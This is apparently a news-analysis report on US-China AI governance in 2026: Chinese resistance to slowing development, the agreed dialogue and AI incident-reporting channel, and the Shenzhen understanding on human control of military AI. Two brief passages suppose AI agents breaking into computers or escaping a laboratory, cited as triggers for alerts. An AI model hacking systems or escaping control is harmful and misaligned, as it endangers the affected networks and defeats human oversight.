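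Chinese companies have been similarly unreceptive. Mint, citing Bloomberg, reports that senior Chinese AI executives have generally not proposed slowing down as a safety measure. At a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December, Gao Wen, a member of China's national advisory committee on AI strategy, said that "development is paramount" and that China should not restrict AI "simply because of one concern or another". He wanted rules to make AI systems trustworthy without holding back the technology. *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) relays these remarks from the South China Morning Post.

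China's government acknowledges that AI could become dangerous but says it can manage the risks while developing AI quickly. Its internet regulator's updated AI safety framework warns of more sophisticated cyberattacks and calls on officials to watch for progress that outruns human control. Xi told Trump in November that the two countries should work together to ensure that AI "always remains under human control", according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). This position leaves room for agreements on safety, but an American slowdown would probably not persuade Beijing to slow down too.

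### What the two governments have agreed

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 that their governments should hold talks on AI, the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed (TAG24, *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said at the time that one aim was to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors".

The first session took place in the United States in September, as part of trade negotiations, according to a Chinese commerce ministry statement carried by the business news outlet Yicai. Bessent led the American side and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese side. The Taiwanese news site UDN reports that the two sides agreed to set up a channel for communicating about major AI incidents and to meet again before the end of the year. China's foreign ministry listed the dialogue and the channel among the results of Xi's visit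 to Washington later that month, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*.

So far the two governments have agreed to the channel only in principle. By mid-November neither had said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each country would first need a domestic system that requires AI companies to report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one government tells the other. He suggested that an AI agent breaking into computers in either country could be one trigger.

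Other subjects have only been up for discussion. Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and AI should not launch major military operations by itself (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This would go further than the 2024 understanding between Xi and President Biden, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons. The Chinese foreign ministry's account of the meeting did not describe any specific safety mechanism (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China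 Safety Coordination*, 2026). The evidence for the agreement on military decisions is therefore Bessent's statement, and nobody has explained how either side would check that the other was complying.

The governments scheduled the next round of the dialogue for 27 November, and Trump and Xi planned to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. None of their announced measures limits how fast either country develops AI or how capable its models may become. The US Commerce Department issued its tighter rules on rented chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, but the meeting went ahead.

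Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most the two countries can agree on. According to VOA, his reason is that the United States is ahead, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. That belief makes it hard to negotiate limits on how fast each side develops AI. A channel for reporting incidents is easier to accept because neither side has to give up any progress. But it would help less with monitoring a slowdown, since an alert about an escaped agent shows that something went wrong in a laboratory, not how far its research has advanced.
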